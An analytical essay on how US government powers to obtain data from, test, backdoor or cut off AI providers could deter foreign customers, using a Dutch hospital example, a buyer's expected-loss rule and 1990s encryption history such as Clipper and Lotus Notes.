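# Government access to AI providers and its effect on adoption abroad

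## What governments can demand of an AI provider

Companies that develop or host artificial intelligence hand over data to governments under legal orders, let officials try new models early, and sometimes stop serving customers when a government insists. An access commitment is any undertaking of this kind, whether the company volunteers it or the law imposes it. Most of the strongest AI models come from a few companies in the United States and are used all over the world, so a commitment to the US government also affects customers who have no say in American law. Some of those customers may switch to alternatives.

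A hospital in the Netherlands might use an American model to summarise patient records, through an American cloud company that runs the service from a data centre in Frankfurt. The US government could order the provider to hand over the hospital's data or require it to help secretly with surveillance. It could also seek a product feature that lets an agency read protected data. It could test the model before the hospital gets access, or order the provider to stop serving the hospital.

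*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) distinguishes the power to cut a customer off (the switch) from the power to access a customer's data (the arm). European politicians often treat these powers as one, although a defence against one is often useless against the other.

### Orders to produce data

U.S. authorities would ordinarily obtain the hospital's data through a criminal investigation. A prosecutor asks a judge for a warrant under the Stored Communications Act, the federal statute on data held by communications and cloud companies. The prosecutor's sworn statement must show probable cause to believe that a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. In 2018 the CLOUD Act amended the statute to require providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is stored inside or outside the United States. The U.S. Department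 of Justice's white paper defending the law, *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), describes the change as a clarification that gave investigators no new power.

The US government can require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Frankfurt. A foreign company can fall under US jurisdiction if it does enough business in the United States. American ownership alone does not establish control, because whether a parent company controls its subsidiary's data depends on the facts. The statute covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services". Hosted AI models seem to fit this description, although the white paper's own examples are email, mobile phones, social media and cloud storage.

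The provider may tell the hospital about the warrant unless a judge forbids it, for instance because notice could endanger someone or lead to the destruction of evidence. Department policy generally limits such gag orders to one year. Under department guidance, prosecutors should also ask an organisation for its own data before going to the provider, where that is practical and does not compromise the case, so a hospital that is not under suspicion might well hear from the prosecutor directly. Prosecutors can depart from this guidance, however.

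A provider can contest a warrant in court. If European law forbids the disclosure, the department expects American judges to weigh the interests of both countries. Customer-held encryption keys offer stronger protection than a court challenge. The hospital alone can unlock its files, so the provider can hand over only scrambled data.

### Secret help with surveillance

Intelligence agencies work under other rules, and the one that matters most to foreign customers is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. It lets agencies target non-Americans whom they reasonably believe to be abroad, without a separate court order for each person. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report from a federal watchdog, describes the process. Each year the Attorney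 General and the Director of National Intelligence certify the programme's purposes and procedures to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. If the court approves, the two officials can send providers written directives that compel their assistance. Analysts then choose "selectors", such as an email address or telephone number, that they believe a target uses.

The agencies targeted about 349,823 people this way in 2025. They may collect only for purposes concerning foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons proliferation or the international drug trade. This makes a Dutch cardiologist an unlikely target and a health ministry official who negotiates with Washington a more plausible one, though both may use the same model through the same cloud service.

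In 2024 Congress widened the class of companies that must help. It now includes any service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, except places such as homes and restaurants. As written, this seems broad enough to cover a firm that only houses another company's AI servers. The Justice Department promised Congress that it would apply the new wording only to the type of company that had escaped a directive in a 2022 court ruling, and told the watchdog that it has kept the promise.

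The hospital would not learn of a directive. A provider can challenge one before the surveillance court, but the government can ask the same court to enforce it, and the court can hold a company that disobeys in contempt. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but directives already in force bind providers until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). As with warrants, storing the data in Europe offers little protection, because in Chavez's reading American legal process can reach any data that an American company can reach.

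Executive Order 12333, a standing presidential directive on the work of the intelligence agencies, covers information that agencies collect abroad by their own means, for example by tapping networks, rather than through a provider. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2020), in a paper meant to help companies justify sending European data to America, stressed that the order cannot compel any company to disclose anything, although a company may choose to help where no law prevents it. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, likewise notes that the surveillance act can force a provider to furnish "technical assistance" but the executive order cannot. This offers the hospital little reassurance. It receives no notice, the provider has no order to contest, and keeping data in Europe does not put it out of reach, because the executive order covers collection overseas. Encrypting the data in transit does help.

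### Built-in access

A government may also want a product to include a feature that lets officials read protected data, which critics call a backdoor. American law is least clear on this kind of demand. The Justice Department calls the CLOUD Act "encryption neutral", meaning that it gives investigators no new authority to make a provider decrypt anything and leaves other countries free to demand decryption under their own laws. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much product redesign could count as "technical assistance" under the surveillance act, because the surveillance court's orders are classified.

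Britain's power is more explicit. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can serve a notice, with a judicial commissioner's approval, that requires a company to keep the ability to remove encryption it has applied. The company can ask for a review but may not tell its customers about the notice. Built-in access defeats the provider's own encryption wherever the data is stored, so the hospital's remaining protection would be encryption that it adds and controls itself.

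### Testing before release

In pre-release testing, a government body examines a new model before the public can use it. In the United States that body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. President Biden's 2023 order directed leading developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on returning to office, and on 2 June 2026 he issued an order creating a mechanism for voluntary collaboration, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Negotiations had shortened the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Kerry's *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026).

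On paper, a developer can refuse, but Chavez suspects that "voluntary" means little when the same government can pull a model from the market. Mayer Brown describes a developer that, at the government's request, released new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

The testers examine the model and don't need the hospital's records, so encryption and the location of the data make no difference. The hospital may even benefit if testing finds a dangerous flaw in time. A suspicious customer could object that an American agency then knows the model's weaknesses before any foreign user does.

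### Orders to stop service

Two bodies of law can lead to a cutoff. The first, sanctions law, rests mostly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once the Treasury lists a person or organisation, American firms may no longer do business with it. President Trump invoked the act in February 2025 to impose sanctions on the International Criminal Court (OFAC, 2025). The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, reportedly then lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. Chavez writes that Microsoft later corrected that testimony, after reporting indicated that the company had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose its service entirely.

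The Commerce Department administers export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security. It can bar supply by destination, use or type of user, including nationality. It can do this without first publishing a general rule, by sending a company an "is-informed" letter saying that the company now needs a licence for particular exports. In June 2026 the department used such a letter to bar foreign nationals from the two most capable models of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The legal basis is uncertain. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau had concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and a bill in Congress that would give the bureau the authority it relied on for the letter.

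A provider has only weak means of challenging an order. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section on export controls exempts the department's decisions from most of the ordinary law on how agencies must act and how courts review them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* rules give a company 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary, who runs the bureau. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it, and the Under Secretary's decision is final within the department. If a case reaches court, the government may show classified evidence to the judge alone. The department also does not need other agencies to agree before it acts. S&P Global (2026) reported that the current Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the June letter had required no review by other agencies.

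The hospital learns of a cutoff as soon as the service stops. Its data centre in Frankfurt and its encryption keys protect the records but can't keep the model available. Even a European-owned replacement might depend on American chips, software or updates, so Chavez doubts that ownership rules can solve the problem.

### Other governments

Like the United States, many other countries claim power over companies within their reach. The US Justice Department lists 16 countries that assert authority to compel production of data stored abroad, including France, Ireland, Brazil and the United Kingdom. The department has an interest in making that comparison, but the Budapest Convention on cybercrime supports it. The treaty requires its more than 60 parties to have the power to order companies on their territory to produce data under the companies' control, with no exception for data stored abroad.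 China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A hospital that leaves an American provider therefore becomes exposed to a different foreign government, unless it moves to a provider that only its own government can reach.

### Why AI differs from storage

Much of the older debate concerned stored files, which customers can protect well by holding the encryption keys themselves. This works poorly for a hosted model, because the service usually needs a prompt in readable form to respond to it. The hospital can keep a discharge letter encrypted in the cloud for years, but the text has to be decrypted when it asks for a summary. Confidential computing reduces this problem by processing data inside protected hardware that the machine's operator cannot read. Chavez thinks it is becoming practical for running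 models but is further off for large-scale training. How long the provider keeps data also matters, because a warrant for stored data cannot produce a conversation that the provider has already deleted.

Prompts can also reveal more than files do. A medical record holds findings, but a doctor's conversation with a model may also include a diagnosis the doctor considered and dropped, a worry about a colleague's mistake, or a remark about the patient's family. Kerry observes more generally that people are giving AI agents access to more and more of their lives.

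The provider also controls the product. It can withdraw or alter a closed model for everyone from one place, and the hospital cannot copy the model to another cloud as it can its files. Alteration might be harder to notice than withdrawal, since the hospital would see only somewhat different answers. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, avoids this particular risk because it can keep running that copy whatever happens to the developer.

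### The Snowden disclosures

Many foreign customers first learned about these powers in June 2013, when the press began publishing classified documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). The 2014 report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board describes the first two programmes to come to light. The NSA collected records of domestic telephone calls in bulk under one, and the government collected the contents of emails and calls of foreigners abroad under the other, known as Section 702. PRISM was the part of the Section 702 programme that worked through internet companies. The NSA now calls it "downstream" collection and defines it as acquiring communications to or from a selector, such as an email address.

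That is much narrower than what the public heard. One of the leaked slides showed the logos of several American internet companies, and the first report said that the NSA was tapping directly into their central servers. Kerry, then acting secretary of commerce, calls this incorrect and recalls knowing at once that it would be a catastrophe for American companies abroad. The next day President Obama reassured Americans that the surveillance "does not apply to U.S. citizens." Section 702 does forbid agencies to target Americans, but people in other countries could infer from his statement that the surveillance applied to them.

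Kerry remembers that a search for alternatives followed, including European data centres and Chancellor Angela Merkel's call for a "European internet". He is recalling events 13 years later and had argued inside the White House that officials were neglecting the commercial damage, so his account is better evidence of alarm than of lost sales. In 2015 an adviser to the EU's top court still repeated the mistaken claim that PRISM gave the NSA "unrestricted access to mass data", which the Future of Privacy Forum (2015) traced partly to incorrect press stories.

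The court's involvement mattered because of the adequacy decision, an EU ruling that a country outside the Union protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely. The test is whether protection is "essentially equivalent" to that within the EU. The court has twice struck down adequacy decisions for the United States. The Commerce Department objected in 2020 that only about half of the EU's member states had required any judicial review of intelligence collection as of 2015. The present decision relies on a 2022 executive order that limits American surveillance and created a review court, and a later president could repeal that order. If the decision were struck down or withdrawn, the Dutch hospital would need another legal basis for sending patient data to America. It might then drop an American provider on its lawyers' advice rather than out of distrust, and sales figures alone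 would not show which was the reason.

### Access and safety cooperation

Foreign customers' reluctance to rely on a provider because of what its home government could make it do is usually called a trust deficit. Whether data orders, secret surveillance and cutoffs create a large enough trust deficit to change what customers buy is a separate question from whether safety cooperation does. The hospital might avoid a provider that has to hand over patient data and still think better of one that lets CAISI test its models for dangerous abilities.

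Customers may not distinguish the two so clearly. CAISI and the export-control bureau are in the same department, and the letter to Anthropic came ten days after the order on voluntary collaboration. Still, the one foreign complaint about testing that Kerry reports was about being excluded, not about spying. Diplomats told him they were frustrated that Project Glasswing, the pre-release review of Anthropic's Mythos model, had at first admitted only American participants.

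## Why a promise to one government can deter customers in other countries

A foreign customer has reason to worry about an American provider's obligations to the US government only if that government might use them against the customer or its country. *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), gives the best-known account of why a government would do so.

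### Hubs

Farrell and Newman argue that a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic in global networks. Banks choosing a system for exchanging payment instructions, for example, tend to join the one that most other banks already use. Companies build these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a government with legal authority over a hub gains two powers. It can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Chavez's "arm" and "switch" are the same two powers applied to cloud services and AI. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor gets a bargaining advantage from its position in a network.

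A government with authority over a hub also needs agencies and laws that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman thought the United States had only some of these for the internet. The NSA and the surveillance laws passed after September 2001 let it watch what happened there, but it had no comparable means of making internet companies cut other countries out, and several administrations believed that an open internet served American interests anyway. Farrell and Newman's assessment no longer holds, at least for AI models, since an export-control office imposed an exclusion with a single letter to Anthropic in June 2026.

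Farrell and Newman also argue that states stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and a footnote extends the point to companies. They expect that the more a government exploits its position in a network, the more others will look for a way around it. Following Drezner, they think America's allies are the most likely to create one, because Western European countries control important hubs or could credibly build new ones. In an April 2025 essay, Farrell and Newman warned that companies such as Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI risked losing access to markets by getting close to President Trump. On this view, a company can lose customers even when it cooperates with a government voluntarily.

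AI models fit the theory less well than payment systems do. A bank that leaves SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that carries most international payment messages, loses its link to some 11,000 other institutions unless they leave too. By contrast, the quality of a hospital's AI-written summaries doesn't depend on which models other hospitals use. Farrell and Newman exempt markets such as oil, which have many suppliers and no single point of control. AI is probably somewhere between oil and SWIFT, because a few companies make the best models but there are rival models, some of which customers can download. If so, customers can leave one at a time, and Washington has less power over each of them than it has over a bank.

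### Whose promise counts

A provider will try to reassure its foreign customers, but it faces what economists call the problem of credible commitment. A promise persuades only if whoever makes it will still have a reason to keep it once breaking it becomes tempting. Before a sale, everyone on the American side gains by promising restraint. After a foreign hospital has built its work around the model, Washington could exploit its dependence, and a careful hospital will consider this before it signs a contract.

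An AI provider cannot guarantee foreign customers continued access, because the U.S. government can order it to cut them off. A sanctions order overrides any contract, so a provider that promises never to cut off a customer may be promising to break the law. Customers will expect the provider to put its obligations to the U.S. government ahead of its promises to them, because courts can enforce those obligations and impose penalties for violating them.

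The remaining option is for the government to limit its own powers. Chavez describes the difficulty as "permanent power, temporary restraint". The powers to cut off customers and take their data come mainly from statutes that only Congress can repeal, but presidents can revoke many of the limits, such as Executive Order 14086, the 2022 order on surveillance.

The US government may also prefer to promise nothing. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, travelled to Washington to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. His first request was for guaranteed access to advanced chips and models, but he went home without even an informal assurance. Reiners concludes that the US government wants loyalty from its allies while reserving the right to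 use its leverage over them.

### A rule for buyers

Without a guarantee, the customer has to estimate the risk. A simple rule is to use the foreign provider when its yearly advantage over the best alternative exceeds the losses the customer should expect from the two powers:

advantage > (chance of disclosure × loss from disclosure) + (chance of cutoff × loss from cutoff)

In an example with invented figures, the American model is worth €100,000 a year more to the Dutch hospital than the best European one. The hospital puts the chance of disclosure at 0.1% a year and the loss at €10 million, so the expected loss is €10,000. It puts the chance of a cutoff at 2% and the loss at €1 million, which adds €20,000. The net gain is €70,000, so the hospital buys the American model.

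Then a cutoff somewhere else makes the news, and the hospital raises its estimate of the chance of a cutoff to 10%. The expected loss from a cutoff becomes 100 and the net gain becomes −10, although the model, the price and the patient records haven't changed. If the hospital can only stay or switch, it should switch. But suppose it can pay 20 a year to keep a second model ready, which would reduce the loss from a cutoff from 1,000 to 200. The expected cutoff loss then drops to 20, and the net gain is 100 − 10 − 20 − 20 = 50.

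| Perceived yearly chance of cutoff | Net gain without a backup | Net gain with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70 | 66 |
| 10% | −10 | 50 |
| 40% | −310 | −10 |

On these figures, the backup pays for itself once the perceived chance of a cutoff passes 2.5%, but the hospital gives up the American model only above 35%. Between those thresholds, it keeps the model and maintains a backup. Many buyers will therefore probably hedge before they leave, so a provider's sales could hold steady while its customers prepare to go. A hospital with a tested backup has already paid part of the cost of leaving, so it might respond faster to a second scare than to the first.

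A second model cannot make leaked records secret again, so customers need a different hedge against disclosure. Encryption and confidential computing can help, but *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that some markets cannot afford the extra cost of confidential computing. Small changes in the estimated chance of disclosure also matter more here because the loss is so large. If the hospital thought the yearly chance was 0.8% instead of 0.1%, its original gain of 70 would vanish. A foreign ministry that valued its secrets at 100,000 would refuse the American model from the start. Customers with the most sensitive data are therefore likely to leave first or never adopt the model.

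The rule leaves out the risks of the alternative. A European provider also answers to a government and may be less reliable. CNAS cites the March 2021 fire at the French company OVH's Strasbourg data centre, which destroyed the data of thousands of customers. It also cites Iranian strikes that disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the United Arab Emirates, where local rules had limited the use of backups abroad. The hospital should compare the risks of both providers, which would make the American one look somewhat better than it does above.

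The hospital also does not know how likely a cutoff is. Reiners thinks Europeans overestimate the danger. He sees the June order as a hasty reaction to an alleged jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. He also thinks a White House that wanted to coerce its allies has less self-destructive ways to do it. He may well be right, but American companies could still lose the sale because the hospital acts on its own estimate.

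The formula has no term for pre-release testing, so testing can reduce demand only if customers think it makes disclosure or a cutoff more likely, for instance because officials who find a flaw might order the model withdrawn.

### Three attempts at self-restraint

If the US government could bind itself convincingly, buyers would probably lower their estimates of both risks. There are three precedents, which differ considerably in what made the government keep its promises.

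After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT to hand over payment records for use against terrorism. SWIFT kept a full copy of its data in Virginia, which made the orders hard to resist. The *New York Times* revealed the programme in 2006. European governments gained strong leverage over the programme in 2010, when SWIFT split its system into American and European zones and the Treasury needed the EU's agreement to keep receiving the European data. The European Parliament rejected the first version of the agreement and accepted a revised one that July.

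The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) describes the controls. The Treasury sends a copy of each request to Europol, the EU's police agency, and SWIFT may release the data only after Europol has confirmed that the request is narrow enough. Before searching the data, an analyst must record the link to terrorism. Overseers, including one appointed by the Commission, can watch searches as they happen and block them. In the three years to November 2021, they checked all 29,807 searches, queried 697 and blocked 114 (about 0.4%).

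The low blocking rate could mean that the analysts are careful or that the overseers are lenient. The reviewers found no breach in the 20 searches they sampled, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. The EU also has its own reasons to be satisfied, since almost half of the leads go to Europol. Still, giving foreigners the power to stop an American search in progress is a much firmer restraint than a statement of good intentions.

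The agreement covers only one route to the data, however. Documents that Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA was accessing payment messages directly. The European Parliament's *Resolution on the suspension of the TFTP agreement* (2013), which passed by 280 votes to 254, asked the Commission to suspend the arrangement. KSL's *EU Parliament urges suspending data deal with US* noted that the vote was not binding and that suspension would need the support of two-thirds of the member states. Malmström, the commissioner responsible, replied in *Statement By Commissioner Malmström On The European Parliament's Resolution* (2013) that there was no sign of a violation, though she was still waiting for some written assurances she had requested. The agreement stayed in force, but it did not protect banks from being cut off from SWIFT. In 2018 SWIFT dropped Iranian banks under threat of American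 sanctions, although the EU opposed the move.

The United States used to degrade the civilian signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS) on purpose. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it gave up the capability itself by committing to build future satellites without it. This is a very strong commitment, because a later president cannot switch on a feature that a satellite does not contain. But it came too late commercially, because Europe was already building its own system, Galileo. Chavez observes that the American assurance did not bring Europe back.

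Open-weight models offer customers the most convincing protection against a cutoff, because the developer cannot recall a copy that a customer has downloaded. CNAS recommends that Washington include American open-weight models in its export packages for a similar reason, but acknowledges that openness weakens the developer's control and safeguards against misuse.

The Trump administration has promised the UAE continued access to American chips as long as it keeps to agreed security terms, and in spring 2026 officials called the promise "ironclad". Chavez notes that it is neither a law nor a general pledge, though he thinks breaking such a public promise without a compelling reason would hurt the United States. He may be right, but the promise is too recent to have been seriously tested. Other countries may also notice that the UAE received an assurance and the EU did not, and conclude that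 such promises depend on staying in Washington's favour.

### Rules for the switch and the arm

Chavez, who has held senior policy jobs at Google and Microsoft, wants Washington to replace favours of this kind with rules. The rules would protect allies and trusted partners that keep their own security commitments, and would focus on systems whose failure would hurt the public, so a Dutch hospital would probably qualify.

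Under his rules for cutoffs, the government could act against a partner only for specific reasons, such as sanctions evasion, the diversion of technology to banned users or the theft of model weights. It would normally give notice, name its legal authority and allow time to fix the problem. It could cut a partner off completely only after lesser steps, such as slowing the service, had failed. It could move faster in narrowly defined emergencies, but AI systems behind essential public services would keep running even then. If officials wanted to restrict a whole model, as they did in June, they would have to justify how broad the order was and choose the narrowest restriction that dealt with the danger.

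Under Chavez's proposal, prosecutors seeking the data of foreign public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure would by default ask the customer first, following Justice Department guidance. They could also go through the customer's government, and the customer could contest the request. Secret surveillance cannot follow this process, so Chavez asks Congress to put the existing safeguards into statute and to protect the officials who rule on complaints. The US government could test the rules in deals under the American AI Exports Program, which supports sales of American AI abroad, and Congress could later make them law.

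One objection is that no state gives up its emergency powers. Chavez accepts this and includes an emergency track in his plan, but the plan's effect then depends heavily on who decides what counts as an emergency. The officials behind the June order feared a serious cybersecurity risk and would presumably have called it an emergency. American courts have little say over export-control decisions, and Chavez's outline names no outside body that could block a cutoff the way the SWIFT overseers can block a search. If the government interprets the rules itself, they would probably still lower the hospital's estimate of the risk, though perhaps not by much.

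Another objection is that talk of sovereignty can be a cover for protectionism, in which case no American assurance will satisfy the people asking for one. Chavez agrees that some European measures are disguised protectionism. As a test, he suggests that if American services under binding assurances still fail to meet Europe's requirements, the requirements are industrial policy. The test works only if the assurances are binding, and a European official could doubt that in good faith.

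In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) objects to the suggestion that Europe should pay almost any price for access to the best American models. A guarantee of supply would not answer her objection, because it does not address the price. Protectionism, price and legal advice are all reasons why a European agency might buy a European model even if it does not distrust Washington.

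### How large the effect might be

American officials sometimes act as if the effect were large. Reiners reports that in 2025 the administration relaxed its controls on Nvidia's chip sales to China because it thought scarcity would only give the market to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival. That decision shows only what officials believed about one market. Farrell and Newman say their arguments offer no "precise predictions" of what rivals and adversaries will do.

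The buyer's rule also doesn't give the number of customers who would leave. Suppose every customer faces the hospital's costs and losses, and the perceived chance of a cutoff rises from 2% to 5%. Customers for whom the American model is worth less than 30 a year had already gone elsewhere. Those for whom it is worth between 30 and 40 now leave, and the rest buy a backup and stay. The group that leaves might be one in a hundred customers or half the market, and finding out requires evidence about real customers.

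## Historical cases: encryption built for one government's access

In the 1990s the US government tried to spread strong encryption that its own agencies could still read. Foreign customers could buy rival products that didn't give the US government this access. That makes the decade a natural place to look for lost sales, but surprisingly little of the evidence consists of sales figures.

### The Clipper chip

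In 1993 an American company could sell any encryption it liked at home, but the State Department treated encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. That April the government offered to let manufacturers freely export products containing a new chip, Clipper, which scrambled telephone calls with a strong cipher designed by the NSA. In return, the government would hold a spare key to every chip, an arrangement known as key escrow. Blaze (2011) describes the offer in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, drawing on his time as a researcher at AT&T.

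Before two Clipper telephones could talk, they exchanged a block of data containing the chip's serial number and the key for that call, which was encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Investigators tapping the line would intercept this block and decrypt its outer layer with a master key common to all the chips. They would then take the serial number to two escrow agents, each holding one part of the chip's permanent key. With both parts, they could reconstruct the permanent key, use it to decrypt the key for the call, and then decrypt the conversation. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* says that the escrow agents would work under strict procedures and that nobody had to use the system.

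Splitting the key between two agencies gave Americans some protection against abuse by a single agency. It did little for a bank in Frankfurt, because both agencies, the Treasury and NIST (the Commerce Department's standards institute), were part of the US government. The German police would not have had a key, so the German government had no reason to recommend the chip. A foreign buyer could get strong encryption without escrow from a local seller, and Clipper offered nothing to make up for the extra risk of US access.

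New America's *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015) reports that only two of the 320 comments NIST received on Clipper were positive, and that a March 1994 poll found 80% of Americans opposed. These figures show only American opinion, however, and Clipper hardly reached foreign customers. Only AT&T made a full product with the chip, a telephone attachment that cost over $1,000. The FBI bought about 9,000 of them to get the market started, but few other buyers followed. Blaze also found that a user could forge the block of data in about 65,000 tries and use the strong cipher without giving the government access.

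The Clinton administration next promoted softer versions in which approved private firms would hold the keys, and it lobbied other governments to adopt them. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse the idea. New America reports that the European Commission rejected it later that year as harmful to privacy and economic growth, and probably ineffective.

The campaign may have hurt American products that had no built-in access, including those of companies that had refused to join the access scheme. An advisory panel to the Commerce Department wrote in 1998 that foreign governments and local security firms often told customers that all American encryption had a back door. The panel thought these governments and competitors had misread US policy, "perhaps deliberately". *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) quotes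 the panel's finding that the policy had damaged the credibility of American security products. The panel did not say how many orders companies had lost as a result.

### Limits on key length

Export rules affected far more products than Clipper did. An encryption key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Before 1996, the munitions list covered products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Late in 1996, the Commerce Department took over most of the controls and allowed exports with keys of up to 56 bits if the manufacturer submitted a plan to develop products with key recovery, which is similar to escrow.

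The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes this as a deliberate attempt to steer manufacturers. Most companies did not want to pay to make two versions of the same product, so an export rule could also change what Americans bought.

By 1999 a manufacturer could export 56-bit products after a single review, and stronger ones to health companies, insurers and online merchants in 45 countries. Other foreign companies could buy stronger products for internal use, but only if the manufacturer included a way to recover the unencrypted text. The House Committee on Commerce's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1999) records the industry's complaint that customers now expected 128-bit encryption. The committee concluded that computer users mostly did not want back-door access in their encryption. It was not neutral, since it was recommending a bill to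 loosen the controls, but the failure of Clipper gives its conclusion some support.

Security officials told the committee that looser rules might not bring the sales that companies hoped for. They said other governments would see an American attempt to dominate the market and would keep the products out. If so, part of the foreign market was closed to American companies whatever the US government did about keys.

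New US rules on encryption exports took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) says they kept a review before sale, reporting afterwards, and a licensing process for strong encryption sold to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". The US government thus gave up most of its influence over what private foreign companies could buy, but kept more over what foreign ministries could buy.

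Limits on key length are an imperfect test of the trust deficit because a short key is weak against everyone. A bank that rejected a 40-bit American browser may have been worried only about thieves, not the NSA. Lotus, the IBM subsidiary that made the email and document program Notes, designed a product that separated the two concerns.

### Lotus Notes

Lotus's customers had lost confidence in 40-bit keys, and the company could not get permission to export longer ones. Ray Ozzie, who led development of Notes, said Lotus had been "desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution", in a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in the IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996).

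The international edition of Notes used 64-bit keys, but it encrypted 24 of those bits so that the NSA could read them. The NSA therefore had to guess only 40 bits to decrypt an intercepted message, while other attackers had to guess all 64. *Differential Workfactor Cryptography* (Kaufman, 1996), the Lotus paper on the technique, is named for this difference in work.

| Product | Keys the NSA might have to try | Keys anyone else might have to try |
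|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 40-bit export product | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion |
| Notes, international edition | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | 2^64, about 18 quintillion |
| Notes, American edition | 2^64, about 18 quintillion | 2^64, about 18 quintillion |

An outsider thus had to do 2^24, or about 16.8 million, times as much work as the agency. The international edition was much safer against criminals than an ordinary export product and no worse against the NSA. It was weaker than the American edition only against the NSA, which makes Notes about the cleanest commercial example of built-in access.

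Lotus announced the deal in January 1996, and the trade press covered it. *Lotus, NSA sing in same key* (1996) said that the compromise conceded the agency's right to spy on foreign targets. The deal still came as news in Sweden 22 months later, when Laurin and Froste (1997) wrote about it in *Secret Swedish E-Mail Can Be Read by the U.S.A*, published in the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*. They reported that Notes was less secure than most of its 400,000 to 500,000 Swedish users believed. People in the Swedish government apparently learned of the arrangement only after thousands of officials and company employees were already using the program.

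In the Swedish article, as quoted in *The Swedes discover Lotus Notes has key escrow!* (1998), Lotus acknowledged that it gave all customers 64-bit keys and deposited 24 bits of each foreign customer's key with the American government.

The Swedish affair is good evidence of embarrassment but weak evidence of lost sales, because an office that had moved its email and documents into Notes would have found it expensive to leave, even if its managers were angry. The 22-month delay also suggests that a press release does little to inform buyers. A study of sales in early 1996, when Lotus disclosed the arrangement, might have found no fall because many of the people who would have objected did not yet know about it.

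### Counting foreign products

Buyers who wanted to avoid American encryption had many foreign alternatives. Hoffman and colleagues found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States by May 1999, 149 more than a survey had listed in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit American standard. The researchers also bought or downloaded several foreign products over the years and judged them, on average, as good as American ones.

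Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the study. The count may still be accurate, but it is a poor guide to sales because a program with ten users counts as much as one with ten million. Some of the growth also came from a more thorough search. Mexico's total, for instance, rose from one to six because the researchers discovered a company that sold five products.

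Their examples of advertising are better evidence of buyers' motives. Utimaco, a German company, guaranteed that no national escrow requirement could endanger its customers' security. Cybernetica, in Estonia, advertised "long keys and no backdoors" and offered to prove it. Most of the other advertisements complained about short keys or American export paperwork. Companies presumably thought customers cared about these issues, but Hoffman and colleagues went looking for such advertisements and did not measure how common they were.

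The best individual case of substitution is Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. German banks could not get strong encryption in the browsers that Netscape and Microsoft were allowed to export, so Brokat sold them software that added it. By 1998, according to the Commerce Department's advisory panel, Brokat had half the European market for internet banking software, and encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. The American companies had lost a whole line of business because their exports lacked one feature. Because that feature was key length, Brokat's success shows what happens when a government makes exports weak, but it shows much less about the effect of access reserved for one agency.

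A 1996 joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had been less alarming. It found that American software still dominated world markets, and that American encryption remained the leading choice wherever strong alternatives were not on sale. It also found that customers could not check how strong a product was and sometimes chose a foreign one because of its label. Both agencies had reason to understate the damage, and the industry had reason to exaggerate it.

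Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the count 17 years later in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016) and found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. They call this two-thirds, although it is nearer 63%. In December 1997 the foreign share was about 41%, or 656 of 1,619 products.

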